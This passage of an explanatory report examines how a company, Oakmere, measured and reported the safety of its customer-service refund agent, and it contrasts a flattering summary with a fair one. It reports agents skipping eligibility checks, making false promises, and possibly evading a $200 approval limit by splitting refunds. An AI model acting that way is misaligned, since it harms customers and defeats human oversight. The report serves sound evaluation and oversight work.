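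Mohammadi (2026) measured this blind spot in *trajectory-judge* by planting faults in an agent's correct runs on a simulated refund desk. When a fault left the agent's reply unchanged, an AI grader that read only the request and the reply flagged the faulty run no more often than the correct one. The same model caught all 200 of these faults when it saw every step and was told to check each one, and it wrongly flagged none of 100 correct runs. However, it usually missed false promises added to the replies, so a company needs to check both the steps and the wording.

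Stricter scoring can greatly change a result. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of 840 runs, but did so while following the required process in only 13.8%. The scoring was harsh, since a single broken requirement failed the run, and a failure doesn't prove an agent broke the law. Even so, a company that checked only outcomes would have reported a success rate five times as high.

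Independence may matter as well as strictness. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an experiment with faults planted in software that an AI agent had written. A separate AI checker that started without the builder's context found more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. The experiment concerned code, so it only indirectly supports using outside testers on a refund agent.

The ten refunds made without a check were correct only because the customers happened to be eligible, and the next customer may not be. Oakmere could still reasonably object that a correct refund harms nobody, so the best solution is to publish both rates, 2.7% for harmful actions alone and 6% with skipped checks included.

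#### Incidents

The incident rate halved while the number of incidents doubled. The drop in the rate could be due to chance, since exact tests give p-values between 0.09 and 0.15, depending on the method.

The choice of denominator has a larger effect. During the year, shops began using the agent for simple questions, such as where a parcel was. These conversations are very unlikely to lead to a wrong refund, but they still count in the total. Conversations about refunds only doubled, from 120,000 to 240,000.

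In October, Oakmere also added a button for reporting refund problems. Of the 18 incidents in the fourth quarter, seven were reported through the button and 11 through the older email and telephone channels.

| Method of counting | First quarter, per 100,000 | Fourth quarter, per 100,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents, across all conversations | 3.0 | 1.5 | Down 50% |
| All incidents, across refund conversations | 7.5 | 7.5 | None |
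| Incidents from the older channels, across refund conversations | 7.5 | 4.6 | Down 39% |

The last two rows give a rough range for the real change. If everyone who used the button would otherwise have sent an email, the rate for refund conversations didn't fall. If none of them would have, it fell by 39%. This assumes customers were otherwise as likely to report a problem as before.

In health care, a new reporting channel can greatly increase the number of reports. *Improving error reporting at the ICU* (Rouw and van Galen, 2015) describes an intensive care unit in Amsterdam that added an "incident button" to its patient records. The unit received as many reports of adverse events in the next 12 weeks as in the previous 12 months. *Learning in radiation oncology* found a smaller increase, from 134 to 164 reports per 1,000 courses of treatment, when cancer clinics replaced paper forms with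 an electronic system.

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, studied 5.9 million reports from English hospitals. They found no association between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate, and concluded against using reporting rates to judge hospital safety. Oakmere met its incident target, but this is weak evidence that the agent became safer.

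#### The late approval step

Oakmere promised to require human approval for refunds of more than $200 by 30 June, but didn't do so until 31 August. In those 62 days, the agent paid 2,100 such refunds without approval, and Oakmere later found that four were wrong. All four fall in the third quarter, so a reader who compares only the first and fourth quarters won't see them.

The approval step may also have improved the test results. Three of the 12 failures in the first quarter were large refunds, which the payment system would now hold until a person had looked at them. Holding them makes customers safer, but it doesn't mean the agent's own judgement has improved.

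### Two summaries of the same year

Oakmere's marketing team writes this version:

> This year we more than doubled the share of launches with an early hazard review. Harmful actions in testing fell by 58%. Our incident rate halved while our agent handled four times as many conversations. A person now approves every large refund. We also invited independent experts to test our agent.

Everything before the last sentence is accurate. The managers who own the indicators write a second version:

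> We met one of our four targets on time, met one late and missed two. We finished hazard reviews before the design freeze for 17 of 22 launches in the fourth quarter (77%), up from 6 of 20 in the first (30%) but short of our 90% target. Our agent took harmful actions in 5 of 400 test conversations, down from 12 of 400, against a target of 4 or fewer. The fall could be chance, and some of this year's new test cases may be easier. An outside tester found 18 failures in 300 conversations (6%), and in ten of these the agent paid a correct refund without checking that the customer was eligible. We confirmed 18 incidents in 1.2 million conversations, compared with 9 in 300,000. The overall rate halved, but the rate in conversations about refunds did not change. A new reporting button probably added to the count. Since 31 August, a person has approved every refund over $200, which we had promised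 by 30 June. Between those dates, we paid 2,100 such refunds without approval, and four were wrong.

The table marks the differences.

| Subject | Flattering version | Fair version | What the flattering version hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard reviews | "More than doubled" | 17 of 22, against a target of 90% | Five launches had no early review |
| Testing | "Fell by 58%" | 5 of 400, down from 12 of 400 | The counts are small, the test changed, and Oakmere missed its target |
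| Incidents | "Rate halved" | Both counts and a second denominator | The count doubled, and the rate for refund conversations stayed the same |
| Large refunds | "Now approves" | The promised date, the actual date and the number of refunds in between | The delay and the four wrong payments |
| Outside test | "Invited independent experts" | 18 of 300, with the main reason | The result |

The fair version is more than twice as long, so a company may want something shorter for its home page. It could use the first sentence of the fair version and the outside tester's 6% figure, with a link to the rest.

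Regulators sometimes act when a company claims more than its evidence supports. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC says its final order allows Workado to make claims about how well such products work only if the claims aren't misleading and the company already has reliable evidence for them. The order applies only to Workado. Oakmere's flattering version contains no false number, but a shop owner who read it would not learn that an outside tester had found failures in 6% of conversations.

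### What Oakmere should change next year

Oakmere should first review the feature that lets the agent pay refunds to a different card, and switch it off until the review is complete. From January, its release system should block any launch without an early review. Oakmere can then keep coverage as a minimum and start publishing how many reviews changed a design.

Oakmere should add new scenarios to its tests rather than repeat the same ones more often. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 1.25%, it would need about 1,100 independent conversations in each round. If that costs too much, it can run fewer and state that it can detect only large changes. Whenever it replaces scenarios, it should run the old and new sets side by side once. Its grading software should check every step the agent takes, and people should check a sample of replies for false promises.

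Oakmere should report incidents per refund conversation, show each reporting channel separately and publish all four quarters. *Getting the whole story* proposes linking patients' complaints with hospital staff's reports, since each group notices different problems. Oakmere could do the same with complaints from customers and reports from shops.

The company should also check 1,000 randomly chosen refund conversations each quarter, because some customers never report a wrong refund. If it found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 720 wrong refunds among the fourth quarter's 240,000 refund conversations. The sample is therefore too small to confirm a rate as low as 7.5 per 100,000, but it could show that customers report only a small fraction of the errors.

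Oakmere should publish the size of each wrong payment too, since a $15 mistake and a $4,000 mistake now count the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) weight an agent's violations by severity. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare disaster. For the same reason, Oakmere should not combine its five indicators into one score.

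Oakmere should make the approval step a release condition, so that the agent gets no new way to pay out money until the payment system can hold large payments for approval. The $200 limit also has a loophole, because an agent could pay a $300 refund as two payments of $150 without approval for either. Oakmere should apply the limit to the total refunded on each order and test it every month by trying to get round it with a trial refund.

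Finally, Oakmere should hire the same tester again, with the same definition of failure and a mix of old and new scenarios, so that next year's result can be compared with this year's. A reasonable target would be 3% or less, half of this year's rate, including skipped checks. The tester should publish the report directly, and Oakmere should print the result beside its own.
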